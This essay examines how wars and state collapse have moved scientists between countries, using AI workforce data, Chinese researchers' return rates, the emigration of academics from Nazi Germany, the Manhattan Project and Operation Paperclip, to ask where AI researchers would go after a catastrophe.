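# Scientific migration after wars and state collapse, and where AI researchers would go after a catastrophe

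## AI talent and where it works now

Wars, persecution and the collapse of states have repeatedly moved scientists between countries, sometimes in large enough numbers to change which country led in a science or a class of weapons. After 1945, for example, German rocket engineers went to work for both the United States and the Soviet Union. Something similar could happen to the people who build artificial intelligence (AI). A catastrophe, meaning a nuclear war or a pandemic severe enough to disable governments or close borders for months or years, would scatter some of them and trap others. Which states they end up in would depend partly on who can travel and who will take them in, and history offers a good deal of evidence on both. But it would depend first on where they are when the catastrophe comes.

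### Terms

AI talent means the people who can design, train and improve the most capable AI systems, a much smaller group than everyone who works with AI. Many of them work at frontier labs, organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States are examples, and DeepSeek in China is close behind them. Training requires compute, which means very large numbers of specialised chips and data centres with the electricity to run them. It produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, but the weights contain no record of how the lab trained it. Some of that know-how is in papers and computer code. The rest is tacit knowledge, such as knowing which experiments are worth running, which people pass on by working together and nobody has fully written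 down.

Researchers and model weights are easier to move than compute. A researcher can board a plane, and the weights of a large model fit on a few storage drives, but a data centre stays where it is.

### How many people, and in which cities

Counts of the AI workforce range from a few hundred people to well over a million, depending on who qualifies. The newest broad count is *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European policy think tank Interface. It uses about 616 million online professional profiles that the data firm Revelio Labs had gathered as of September 2025. Interface classed about 1.6 million of these people, in 84 countries, as AI professionals and sorted them into tiers. Tier 0 includes people with an interest in AI or a non-technical job in the industry. Tier 1 includes software developers and data scientists who do not build advanced AI. Tier 2 includes people who develop,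 apply or research deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading models.

Only tier 2 comes close to AI talent in the strict sense, and it is still far too broad, since it includes engineers who adapt existing image-recognition models for factory cameras. Even so, Germany, which ranks fourth in the world, has only a little over 17,000 people in that tier, including just over 3,000 in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin. The United States has the most people in tier 2, though its lead is narrowing. India has the most in each of the two lower tiers, and Bengaluru alone has over 207,000 AI professionals of all kinds, more than double the number in any American city.

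The specialists cluster in a small number of cities. San Francisco has 3.34 tier 2 professionals for every 1,000 inhabitants, Seattle 2.81 and Amsterdam 2.46. Eleven of the 25 metropolitan areas with the most AI workers are American, and only three (Munich, Amsterdam and Berlin) are in the European Union. Some small states also have more AI workers than their populations suggest. Israel ranks seventh in the world in tier 2, and Singapore has the highest density of AI workers of any country in the data. Damage to a handful of cities could therefore affect a large part of the field outside China.

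The figures are limited to people outside China because Interface has almost no data on China's domestic workforce, few of whom keep profiles on the sites that Revelio Labs collects data from. The tiers are also rough, since a language model assigned them and chose the right one for 80% of a test set of 100 profiles. Interface's data are better for comparing places than for counting the people at the top.

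The author lists of a single lab are a better guide to how many such people there are. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, identifies 356 people who signed DeepSeek's seven foundational papers, up to the one for its V4 model of April 2026. Only 31 of them signed all seven. A recruiter cited in ChinaTechNews's *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimated that about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model. If each had a team the size of DeepSeek's author list, China would have a little over 4,000 people in this group. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because labs differ in size and an author list can include people who played a minor part.

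### The balance between the United States and China

The best comparison between countries comes from NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026) followed the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 conference. It found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States.

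This reversal is recent. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that American institutions had 59% of the authors at NeurIPS 2019 and Chinese institutions had 11%. For 2022 it gives 42% and 28%, while Ma and Yang give 46% and 27%; the difference does not affect the trend. The earlier figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, and Ma and Yang's study is the successor to its Global AI Talent Tracker. A website that names no publisher also offers a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, but it is a different work, and its results contradict those of the Carnegie study.

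Ma and Yang treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. On that measure, 57% of the 2025 authors were of Chinese origin and 13% of American origin. Of the Chinese-origin group, 69% worked in China, up from 57% three years earlier. Of the American-origin group, 89% worked in the United States. Chinese-origin researchers working in China therefore made up about 39% of the whole sample, nearly all of the 41% who worked there. By contrast, American-origin researchers working in the United States made up less than 12% of the sample, about a third of the 34% who worked there. The other two thirds of researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad.

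China has more of these researchers, but more of them leave than arrive. The study found a net loss of 1,729 people for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. For every researcher of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. China has offered a visa for scientists and generous grants to attract foreigners but has struggled to recruit them, according to The Straits Times article *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The growth in its number of researchers has come from keeping its own graduates.

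NeurIPS authorship is probably a weaker measure of AI talent in the strict sense than it used to be. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, by the count in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and 5,823 in 2025, so its authors are now a less select group. Universities also make up a large part of the sample. Peking University and Tsinghua University now rank first and second among workplaces, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), whereas Google ranked first in 2022. The leading American labs publish little about how they train their best models, and their staff can be among the most skilled people in the field without appearing at a conference. The United States could therefore lead in people who have trained a frontier model, even though China leads in NeurIPS authors.

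### Who stayed and who went back

Chinese-trained researchers in the United States are the largest group with an obvious second country to go to. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where 100 of them worked in 2025. These were all the people in a sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere.

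This happened during six years of visa trouble, espionage investigations and pandemic travel bans, and it is close to the long-run pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed. With a sample of only 100, sampling error alone means the true rate of return could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that researchers already established in America had left in large numbers. Most of the 87 had established careers, 41 at companies and 40 as professors.

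The ten who left had more influence than their small number suggests. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. The Financial Times writer Zijing Wu reports in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Apple wanted to hire Yang, a former intern at Google and Meta, but he told his supervisor that he would always regret not trying to start a company. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in Beijing. By July 2026 its Kimi K3 model ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot had raised more than a billion dollars, and a returning researcher with the same know-how but without money and chips would have achieved far less.

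The DeepSeek data seem at first to show a much higher rate of return than one in ten. Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3% of the lab's authors who had worked or studied in more than one country had ended up in China. Most of the 80 authors with an American affiliation on record are now there too.

Both figures can be right because the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in the United States and tracked where they went. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a group that leaves out almost everyone who stayed in America. If 1,000 Chinese researchers worked in the United States and 100 of them went home, all to the same lab, the return rate would be 10% among the original 1,000 but 100% among lab members with American experience. The 70.3% figure therefore describes how DeepSeek got its staff, not the odds that a given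 researcher in California will leave. The same caution applies to the finding that long stays in America did not make authors less likely to return, which also rests on only 13 people.

What the DeepSeek study adds is a group that Sheehan and Zhuang's method could not detect. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations are known, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. A lab close to the frontier can evidently draw more than half of its authors from people who never worked or studied abroad. Foreign experience may still matter more at the core, since only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers belong to this home-trained group. (For 85 of the 356 authors there was no usable record.)

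Reports of scientists returning to China have since become more common. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent scientists who left American posts for China in the first eight months of 2026. It also cites a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in which the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Those figures cover all sciences, not just AI, and some of the rise must reflect the growth of Chinese research. The reported motives are insecure funding and suspicion in the United States, and larger research budgets and the chance to do frontier work in China. Pay is often a reason to stay in the United States, since Silicon Valley still frequently pays two or three times as much as China's big technology firms.

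Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the magazine that such a researcher takes along tacit knowledge, such as which research questions are most useful. Lee thought that the shrinking flow of new students might eventually matter more than the departures, and the data are consistent with that view. The share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors working in China rose by 12 percentage points in three years, which a one-in-ten rate of return over six years could not produce by itself. Most of the rise must come from people who never left, whether because good jobs were waiting at home, because American visas had become harder to get or, for some, because China now restricts who may leave the country.

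According to Interface's data, the Chinese-trained share of the AI workforce in the United States fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025. It also fell in Singapore and France. Interface connects this with China's efforts to bring people home. But the Indian-trained share in the United States rose from 15.6% to 19.0% over the same period, and growth in one group lowers the share of the others even if nobody leaves. The database barely covers China, so it cannot show whether people missing from the later American figures moved there.

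The studies suggest that if borders closed tomorrow, most Chinese-trained researchers would already be in China, which was not true in 2019, but a large minority would be abroad. By Ma and Yang's figures, close to 18% of all the NeurIPS authors they traced have a Chinese first degree and work outside China, most of them probably in the United States. Where this group would go after a catastrophe is the hardest to predict. Peacetime return rates are a weak guide, because Yang Zhilin and the others who went back had a job or a company to go to, working governments in both countries, and time to choose.

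The evidence on moves made under worse conditions is historical. Nazi Germany dismissed scholars from 1933 onward and for some years let them leave, so their cases are the best record of who gets out and who finds them a post. In 1945 the victorious armies made much of the decision about who moved and where, and they recruited German engineers or took them by force, partly to keep the other victors from getting them. After 1991 the Soviet Union's successor states could no longer pay their scientists properly, although the laboratories were still standing. COVID-19 closed borders nearly everywhere but left buildings and equipment intact, which helps to separate the effect of closure from the effect of destruction. The wars of 2022 to 2026 affected software engineers and AI researchers directly, and they can work from a laptop in another country if they are free to go.

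## How scholars dismissed in Nazi Germany got out, and what decided where they went

The Nazi government took office in January 1933 and began dismissing academics that April. By 1939 about 20% of academics in Germany had lost their positions. To continue working abroad, a scholar had to find an employer, get a visa and leave while it was still possible. Until the war began, finding an employer was usually the hardest part.

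### The dismissals

The *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* of April 7, 1933 (available in English from German History in Documents and Images) ordered the retirement of civil servants "of non-Aryan descent", and university professors were civil servants. Four days later, the *First Ordinance to Implement the Law for the Re-Establishment of Lifelong Civil Service* (1933) defined this as having at least one Jewish parent or grandparent, so the law also applied to baptised Christians with Jewish ancestry. Anyone dismissed with less than ten years of service received no pension. A separate paragraph of the law allowed the government to remove political opponents.

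The law exempted Jewish civil servants who were already in service on August 1, 1914, who had fought at the front in the First World War, or who had lost a father or son in it. These exemptions lasted until the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935, and the remaining Jewish officials had to leave their posts by the end of that year. In 1937 the government began dismissing professors with Jewish wives.

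*Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (Grüttner and Kinas, 2007) uses the records of 15 of the 23 German universities to estimate that the universities as a whole dismissed 18.6% of their teaching staff, or 19.3% including the few who resigned in protest. About four in five dismissals were on racial grounds. Frankfurt and Berlin lost more than a third of their staff, while Tübingen lost only eight people because it had hired almost no Jews before 1933. Colleagues who kept their posts did little to help, according to *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45* (Grüttner, 2022).

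The regime did not try to keep the people it dismissed. It did not formally ban emigration until October 1941, though it used a "Reich Flight Tax" to seize the assets of Jews who left. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024), the fullest record of what happened to them, lists 1,370 dismissed academics of Jewish descent and traces 1,327 of them year by year. Just over half had emigrated by the start of 1935, 74% by the start of 1939 and 81% by the start of 1945. Among German Jews in general, 31% had left by 1939 and 51% by 1945. The Nazis murdered about 6% of the academics or drove them to their deaths.

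Grüttner and Kinas found a lower emigration rate, 62% of 901 people. The 901 include people dismissed for their politics or because of a spouse, many of whom were in less danger if they stayed.

### Finding a post and a visa

Universities abroad had few jobs to offer after the Great Depression, and many were reluctant to hire Jews. Britain's academic community was especially small. The historian David Zimmerman, quoted by the University of Victoria (2002), put it at 6,000 people, so even a few hundred newcomers were a large addition.

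Academics in Britain and the United States set up committees to find posts for dismissed scholars and help pay for them. The Academic Assistance Council, renamed the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning in 1936 and now called Cara, began in London on May 22, 1933, with 41 signatories. It raised £100,000 by 1939, according to Cara's *22 May 1933* (2023), which also gives the number of signatories. According to Hektoen International, the council stressed that many of Hitler's victims had no Jewish connection because there was antisemitism in Britain. Its American counterpart, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars, had similar trouble. Wilson College's *Edward R. Murrow* quotes Murrow, the committee's assistant director, complaining of "the general indifference of the university world" and describes his complaint about growing antisemitism in America.

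The committees could help only a minority of those who asked. About 6,000 scholars and professionals appealed to the Emergency Committee, and 335 received grants, according to the guide to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*. Zimmerman writes that the British society helped place more than 2,500 people, but that seems too high. Brinson's *Imperial College and the Refugees from Nazism* cites figures for the society's 1939 register that add up to 2,226 names, and a register of applicants would include many who never found a post.

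The Rockefeller Foundation, which had financed much European research between the wars, helped 303 scholars. It typically offered to pay half of a scholar's salary if a university paid the rest. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, its later rules required candidates to be outstanding in their field, still in their productive years and likely to improve American scholarship. In June 1940 Joseph Willits, the foundation's director for the social sciences, proposed that it "shop for the best" and insisted that this was not a relief programme. The foundation was recruiting scholars as well as rescuing them, and its rules favoured those who already had a reputation.

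A job offer also mattered because of American immigration law. The United States had set annual quotas by country of birth in 1924, and for most of the 1930s its consuls filled only part of the German quota, refusing applicants who seemed likely to need public support. Professors could enter outside the quota if they had a teaching post waiting, and the Rockefeller Foundation required an assurance of at least two years' employment. Under the law, professors were also expected to have taught during the two years before they applied, so a scholar who lost a post in 1933 and spent several years looking for another could lose the exemption.

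Laurel Leff, who wrote a book about the applicants the United States turned away, told Inside Higher Ed that precise numbers are hard to get.

Once the war began, a job and a visa were often not enough to get a scholar out of Europe. The foundation made 89 awards under the emergency programme it began in 1940, but only 52 of the scholars reached America and took up posts. Six spent part of their travel money but never got out of Europe, and the other 31 either could not leave or declined the offer. The physiologist Otto Meyerhof, a Nobel laureate living in France, had a post at the University of Pennsylvania and an American visa. But the armistice between France and Germany barred German émigrés from leaving France, and even the US State Department could not get him an exit permit. He and his wife crossed the Pyrenees on foot with smugglers' help.

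The French historian Marc Bloch had an invitation and American visas for himself, his wife and four of their six children. He would not go without the other two. A French law of 1941 then prevented his eldest sons from leaving because they were of military age. Bloch stayed and joined the Resistance, and the Gestapo shot and killed him in June 1944.

### Where they went

By 1945, about two thirds of the emigrants in Becker and colleagues' data were in the United States (473) or Britain (246). Another 67 were in Palestine, 46 in Switzerland and 36 in Turkey. Brinson reports that around half of the displaced academics went to Britain first, and a large share of those who settled in America had come through Britain.

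Turkey was outside the scientific centre, but it could attract scholars when better-known universities had no room for them. It had more difficulty keeping them. In 1933 its government was replacing the old university in Istanbul with a new one and needed professors immediately. Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist who had lost his post in Frankfurt, had just founded an association in Zurich to find work for German scholars. He travelled to Turkey that summer and negotiated about thirty posts at once. Between 1934 and 1945, 51 of the academics in Becker and colleagues' data worked at Istanbul at some point, more than at any other university except Cambridge, which had 57. Only 36 were in Turkey by 1945, so at least 15 must have moved on.

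### The people who left first

Richard Courant directed the mathematics institute at Göttingen. The government put him on leave in April 1933, even though he had been wounded in the First World War. He spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. His position there was insecure at first, but dozens of former colleagues wrote to him asking for help.

Becker and colleagues found documents showing that Courant helped at least eight of them. He secured Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge, helped him get a permanent one at the University of Kentucky, and later brought him to New York. To help Kurt Friedrichs, he wrote to everyone he knew who was interested in applied mathematics. Most of the eight did not join Courant's department. Their first or later posts included Stanford, Northwestern, and William Penn College, a small school in Iowa.

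Courant was famous, so his case alone cannot show that such help mattered in general. Becker and coauthors counted each scholar's early émigré colleagues, meaning Jewish academics who had worked in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 and had emigrated by January 1, 1935. Of the 58 mathematicians with at least one such colleague, 83% had left by 1945, compared with half of the ten who had none.

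A simple comparison like this can mislead, because scholars who had many colleagues may also have been more talented or more willing to move, and might have left without help. The exemptions in the 1933 law helped to address this problem. Whether a Jewish professor lost his job in 1933 or in 1935 often depended on whether he had fought at the front in the First World War, and those dismissed early were much more likely to emigrate early. A scholar whose colleagues had not fought therefore had more contacts abroad by 1935, for a reason unrelated to his own talent or plans.

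The researchers used the number of a scholar's colleagues who were dismissed early to predict how many emigrated early, then measured how that predicted number affected the scholar's own chance of leaving. This is an instrumental-variable method. Each additional colleague dismissed early added about 0.6 early émigrés to a scholar's contacts. The comparison controlled for each person's workplaces and subject, so it relied on small differences in when people had worked there. Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for example, moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and later emigrated early. A mathematician who had joined Göttingen before that move had one more tie to an early émigré than a mathematician who arrived afterwards.

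The estimated effects of having ten more early émigrés among one's former colleagues were as follows.

| Ties or scholars considered | Rise in the chance of emigrating by 1939 |
|---|---|
| All ties, all scholars | 5.0 percentage points |
| Ties to colleagues from 1933 | 9.7 points |
| Ties to colleagues from 1929–1932 only | 5.0 points |
| Scholars in natural sciences and medicine | 3.5 points |
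| Scholars in social sciences and humanities | 14.8 points |
| Fields with shorter, more frequent publications | 3.1 points |
| Fields with longer, rarer publications | 21.5 points |

The method would fail if a colleague's dismissal scared people into leaving even when the colleague gave them no help. Becker and colleagues answer that everyone already knew of the danger, since newspapers reported new suspensions almost daily. They also ran the analysis 1,000 times with scholars assigned to the wrong subjects, which removed the real ties but kept the moves between cities. None of these runs produced an effect as large as the one found with the correct subjects.

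The overall effect is modest. The average academic had 11 such ties, which would account for five or six percentage points of a 74% chance of leaving, so many scholars would have got out without them. Ties probably mattered more to those still in Germany in 1935, fewer than half of whom left by 1939. For them, ten more ties raised the chance of leaving by about 14 percentage points, though this estimate is less secure because staying until then was partly a choice. A larger effect in later years is plausible, since émigrés had to settle somewhere before they could help others.

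Recent colleagues who had emigrated early had about twice as much effect as early émigrés who had been colleagues a few years before, even though lives were at stake. Early émigrés may have known more about their recent colleagues' current work, or they may have had limited time and could ask only so many favours. Family ties had a somewhat smaller effect than professional ones. Early émigrés from the wider Jewish community in the same city had no effect, although other research has found that they did matter for German Jews in general.

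The differences between fields suggest that the early émigrés helped mainly by vouching for other scholars. Universities around the world subscribed to German scientific journals, so a physics department in Manchester could judge a German physicist from published work. In subjects such as history, scholars wrote a few long books in their own language, so a foreign university had a greater need for someone who could vouch for them. Mathematics was also a slow-publishing field, which may be why Courant's letters were so valuable.

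Although science was international, not all refugee scientists found work easily. Epstein (2005), in *European Jewish Refugee Chemists in the United States*, studied 35 chemists and found that some had difficulty adjusting to American science. The chemists built an informal network to help one another find positions.

Early émigrés also influenced where people went. Scholars with ten more ties to people in the United States or Britain were 43 percentage points more likely to go to one of those two countries and 30 points less likely to go anywhere else. Ties to people in other countries had the opposite effect, of a similar size. These ties mostly redirected people who would probably have left anyway. Two scholars who had been colleagues in Germany had a 5% chance of working in the same foreign city and subject at some point, compared with 0.3% for two who had not.

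The evidence on where scholars went is weaker than the evidence on leaving. Early dismissal made people emigrate sooner but did not determine where they went, so Becker and colleagues could not use it to isolate what caused them to end up in a particular place. Former colleagues may have gone to the same place partly because they did similar work and the same universities wanted them. Still, the pattern is consistent with the letters and testimonials in Courant's case.

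### The physicists and the atomic bomb

About a hundred refugee physicists reached the United States, according to a figure Epstein cites, compared with perhaps a thousand or more chemists. Britain and America had no military reason to favor physicists before December 1938, when nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom that makes a bomb possible, was discovered. By then, most of the physicists who would matter to the development of the bomb had been abroad for years in ordinary academic jobs.

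Refugee scientists were among the first to see the danger that Germany might build a uranium bomb. In August 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Berlin in 1933, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about it. The American response was slow and small. Two refugees in Birmingham made the decisive calculation, partly because of the rules on enemy aliens.

When Britain declared war in September 1939, Germans and Austrians living there became enemy aliens. Tribunals reviewed more than 70,000 of them and at first interned only a few hundred, though they placed restrictions on several thousand others. But in May and June 1940, as France was falling, the government interned about 27,000 people, many of them Jewish refugees, with no general exemption for scientists. It shipped several thousand of the internees to Canada and Australia.

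Rudolf Peierls, born in Berlin, was on a fellowship in Cambridge when Hitler took power, and he stayed in Britain. By 1940 he was a professor at Birmingham and had just become a British citizen. Otto Frisch, an Austrian who had lost a post in Hamburg in 1933, had reached Birmingham by way of London and Copenhagen and was still an enemy alien. Security rules barred Frisch from the physics department's most urgent secret work, which was on radar, but he was free to think about uranium because it did not yet seem important enough to be secret.

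Most physicists believed that a bomb would need tons of uranium and would be too heavy for an aircraft. They were thinking of natural uranium, less than 1% of which is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Frisch asked how much uranium-235 a bomb would need if the isotope could be separated out. Using a formula Peierls had already published, he and Peierls calculated about a pound. Their estimate was many times too low because they had overestimated how readily the atoms would split, but a bomber could still carry the true amount. They also concluded that an industrial plant could probably separate the material, and that the explosion would equal thousands of tons of dynamite.

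Frisch and Peierls set this out in a memorandum in March 1940. The head of their department, Mark Oliphant, passed it to the government, which formed a committee to study the question. At first the committee would not admit either of them because of their origins, although the idea was theirs. The committee's report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible and helped to persuade American officials to begin the full-scale effort that became the Manhattan Project. Frisch and Peierls joined its laboratory at Los Alamos as members of a British team.

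American officials were also uneasy about the refugees they relied on. The army refused Einstein a security clearance in 1940. Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy in 1938, was officially an enemy alien for most of 1942 and needed permission to travel, even though he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted to intern Szilard, but the Secretary of War refused. Some refugees still rose to senior posts in the project, including Hans Bethe, who had been dismissed from Tübingen in 1933 and led the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

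Klaus Fuchs justified the officials' fears. A member of the German Communist Party, he fled in 1933 and studied in Bristol before moving to Edinburgh, where he worked under the refugee physicist Max Born. In 1940 Britain interned Fuchs and sent him to Canada, then let him return. In 1941 Peierls needed a theoretician for the bomb work and asked for Fuchs. The security services had reports of his communism, and officials first told Peierls to reveal as little as possible. Peierls replied that Fuchs would be useless unless he was fully informed, and they gave way. Fuchs began passing information to the Soviet Union that same year. He went on to Los Alamos, where he gave Soviet agents a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, and he did not confess until 1950.

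Fuchs reached the project through refugees who knew his work, much as Courant's colleagues had reached American universities. Such contacts were good at identifying talent but not at judging loyalty. Yet excluding refugees would not have kept the bomb secret, because Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied at Los Alamos, were born in New York.

### Would the project have succeeded without them?

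Becker and colleagues illustrate the émigrés' importance with two charts of the Manhattan Project's key scientists, one with the émigrés from Europe and one without. The second omits about a quarter of some forty names, including Bethe, Fermi, Szilard, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann. The list comes from Wikipedia and is at best a rough guide. It leaves out Frisch and Peierls, and its émigrés include people whom Hitler did not drive to America, such as Maria Goeppert Mayer, who had moved there with her American husband in 1930.

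The émigrés' share of the names doesn't show how the project would have gone without them. Americans such as Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence held many of the leading posts, and the United States had its own money and industry to build enormous plants. Other physicists would probably have reached the same conclusion about uranium-235 eventually. The émigrés therefore most plausibly made the bomb come sooner. They raised the alarm in 1939, and Frisch and Peierls gave a reason to act in 1940, when few others were looking for one.

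The first atomic bomb test took place in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered and less than a month before the bombing of Hiroshima. A delay of even several months could have meant the war ended before the bomb was ready, but nobody has a sound way to estimate how long the delay would have been.

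## How the victors of 1945 divided Germany's scientists and engineers

Scholars dismissed in the 1930s had to look for work abroad, but in 1945 foreign governments came to Germany to recruit. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied the country, and each looked for the people who had built Germany's rockets, jet aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons. Most of these experts had served the Nazi government willingly. They had little control over which army reached them first, though many could bargain over where they worked next.

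### Finding the experts

Search teams followed closely behind the fighting troops. Investigators from the Anglo-American Combined Intelligence Objectives Subcommittee confiscated papers and questioned scientists as the armies captured research sites (Schumm, 2014, *What Was Operation Paperclip?*). Operation Lusty, the American search for aviation technology, covered 9,132 sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists*. One was a large aeronautical laboratory near Braunschweig that the Allies had not known about.

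The American-led Alsos mission looked for a German atomic bomb. According to public accounts summarised by the Rider Institute (2024), it found little beyond an unfinished reactor at Haigerloch and some papers on basic nuclear physics. The institute suspects that Alsos overlooked more advanced work, but this view is contested.

The Americans also had a register of 15,000 scientists that Werner Osenberg, a German engineer, had compiled during the war. German officials had torn it up and tried to flush it down a toilet at Bonn University as the Allies approached. According to Djangi (2025), in *How Operation Paperclip brought Nazi scientists to the U.S*, the recovered pages helped American officials decide whom to recruit.

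At first the Allies hoped to get much of what they wanted from documents. The American programme screened about three billion pages from German factories and institutes. But the historian Douglas O'Reagan found that written reports repeatedly proved insufficient. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer's 1948 remark that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." O'Reagan found that taking over a technology required working closely with Germans for a sustained period.

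The Allies also detained some experts to prevent other Allies from recruiting them. Britain held ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at a country house called Farm Hall. They could teach the builders of the American bomb very little, but Mick writes in *Serving Two Dictators* that they were held to keep them out of Soviet reach. Hall (2019) reports in *A Completely Open Race* that when a group of atomic scientists returned to Germany after interrogation in Britain, the British watched them day and night, at almost prohibitive cost, in case someone kidnapped or murdered them.

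### Moving people before the zones changed hands

When the fighting stopped, American and British troops held Saxony and Thuringia, which the Allies had agreed to hand over to the Soviet Union that summer. This gave the Western armies a few weeks to remove what they wanted. They stripped the underground factory near Nordhausen that had made the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and moved nearby technicians to the British zone. The British took 250 experts and their families out of the areas their troops held.

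The US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, the home of the optics firm Carl Zeiss, to Heidenheim in the American zone. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, notes that only a small selection of the Jena group went to work in America. So for most of them, the move mainly prevented the Soviet Union from employing them.

Some of those who left Thuringia went willingly. The Western powers pressured others, for example by detaining them first, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. Stalin protested about the removals at the Potsdam Conference in July 1945. Yet Soviet officials had done much the same in Berlin before handing over the city's western sectors. They persuaded most of the scientific staff of several research institutes in the Dahlem district to leave, and offered lard as proof that they would look after the families.

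### American contracts and security files

The American recruitment programme began in July 1945, officially to help shorten the war with Japan, and was later renamed Paperclip. A military office called the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA) ran it. The agency compiled lists of candidates, investigated their pasts and matched them with laboratories, usually military ones, that would give them contracts.

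Hagmann traces the recruitment of Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer who had worked on fuses for German bombs and shells. Ziegler signed a contract with the US Army Signal Corps in March 1947 and left for New Jersey before a German court had ruled on his Nazi past. The court later dropped the case because he was absent.

Ziegler had no valid visa, so he lived in military custody. An officer reported regularly on his work and behaviour, and investigators read his private letters. In May 1949 an escort took him to Niagara Falls, where he crossed into Canada and came back as a legal immigrant. He became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954, and he later directed a laboratory with 400 staff. Refugee professors in the 1930s had to qualify for a visa before they sailed, but the army arranged Ziegler's paperwork after he arrived.

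Recruits without a contract were in a weaker position. The microchemist Editha Karl-Kroupa, one of very few women in the programme, arrived in 1953 and stayed at a New York hotel that the JIOA used as a transit centre. The agency wrote to more than 20 companies before Monsanto hired her, more than six months after she arrived.

Sources disagree about how many people came. The usual figure is 1,600, which Schumm gives for the scientists alone, adding that their families came too. *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memorandum of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, counts arrivals up to the early 1970s and gives "at least 1,600 scientists and their dependents", which seems to include the families. Djangi counts 1,500 scientists by 1962.

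Hagmann reports a lower figure of 642 specialists by the end of 1952 and cites the historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of about 900 from Germany and Austria. The National Archives hold files on 1,704 people, but some never left Europe and others came by different routes. The counts differ partly because they cover different dates, and recruitment continued under new names, first Project 63 and then the Defense Scientist Immigration Program. The number of Germans and Austrians alone was probably closer to 900 than to 1,600.

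### From using experts to denying them to Moscow

American officials called the use of German knowledge "exploitation". They used "denial" to mean recruiting or holding experts mainly to keep them from working for a rival. Both motives were present from the start, but denial became more important as relations with Moscow worsened.

The United States had little to learn from Germany's atomic physicists. In November 1946 General Groves of the Manhattan Project objected to letting any foreign physicist near American atomic work, even one as eminent as Otto Hahn. But American officials still wanted to keep such people from working for the Soviet Union. By 1949 they had a list of Austrians they meant to keep from returning to Austria "at all costs", because Vienna was surrounded by the Soviet zone. The list included Lise Meitner and Erwin Schrödinger, who had both fled the Nazis in 1938.

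In July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, advised Washington to stop trying to deny others the use of scientists still living in Germany and Austria, and instead to move the important ones and their families to America or Britain. Washington replied that it was considering expanding Paperclip to deny scientists to others as well as to exploit their skills, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File*. The expanded programme would allow up to 1,000 scientists in the United States at once, and they could stay longer and bring their families. President Truman approved the expansion that September.

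Britain's intelligence committee warned in May 1946 that the combination of German brains and Russian resources might prove the most important result of the occupation. In December a cabinet committee under the prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed in principle to deny the Soviet Union any German expert within British reach who could add substantially to its military strength.

Denying German experts to the Soviets was hard because those who wanted to leave needed a reason to stay. The British paid German specialists an average of 400 marks a month, while Soviet salaries ran from 800 to 8,000 marks and came with double rations. The British also restricted research with possible military uses, and their officials worried that "mental starvation" would drive more idle scientists east than hunger would.

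American officials had similar trouble. The physicist Josef Schintlmeister, who already worked for the Soviet Union, came to the American zone on a recruiting trip, but the Americans could not make him a firm job offer. They considered kidnapping him or making the Soviets distrust him, but he went back to Russia. A CIA officer's *German Scientists* (1950), which records the episode, calls the early denial programme "almost a complete failure" and says that controls on movement would not work unless scientists also had real scientific and economic reasons to stay.

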